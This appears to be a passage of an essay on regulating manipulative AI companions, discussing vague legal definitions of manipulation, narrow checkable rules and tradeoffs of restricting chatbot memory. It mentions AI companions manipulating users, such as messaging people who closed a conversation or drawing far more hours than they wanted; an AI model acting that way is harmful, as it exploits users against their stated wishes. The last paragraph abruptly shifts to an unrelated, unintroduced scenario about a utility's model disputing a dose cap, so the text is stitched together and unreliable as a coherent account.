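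Vague definitions are a separate problem, because a company can't follow a rule it doesn't understand. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) examined a draft of the manipulation ban and proposed identifying purposeful manipulation by incentive, intent and covertness, but warned that covertness is only a rough guide. Carroll and colleagues add that deciding which changes in belief are harmful is a political judgement. Even well-established bans on market manipulation differ on intent, which US law requires and British law doesn't.

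Regulators can reserve the broad ban for extreme cases and write narrower rules that an inspector can check. For instance, they could forbid an AI companion from messaging a user who has closed the conversation. Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a service next month. If a companion's users typically wanted 10 hours and spent 40, a regulator would have a reason to investigate without first defining manipulation. Stated wishes aren't always wise, but they are better evidence of consent than hours of use alone.

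Finally, restricting a chatbot's communication can keep people from getting good advice. The same abilities that make a chatbot dangerous can help people quit smoking or stop believing a false conspiracy theory. A chatbot can't coach someone well if it forgets every conversation, so a uniform ban on memory would protect some people but make the service worse for others. Limits can depend on the use, with memory off by default but available to people who ask for help with a goal of their own.

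The utility's model might be right that the dose cap is dangerous, in which case a ban on the topic would hide a real fault. The utility could instead let the model file its readings and reasons in a fixed-format report, which would go to two off-duty engineers. They could check the evidence the next day without the model taking part in the discussion. The engineer on the night shift would have no authority to remove the cap, but she could still approve a single higher dose if a reservoir needed one before morning.
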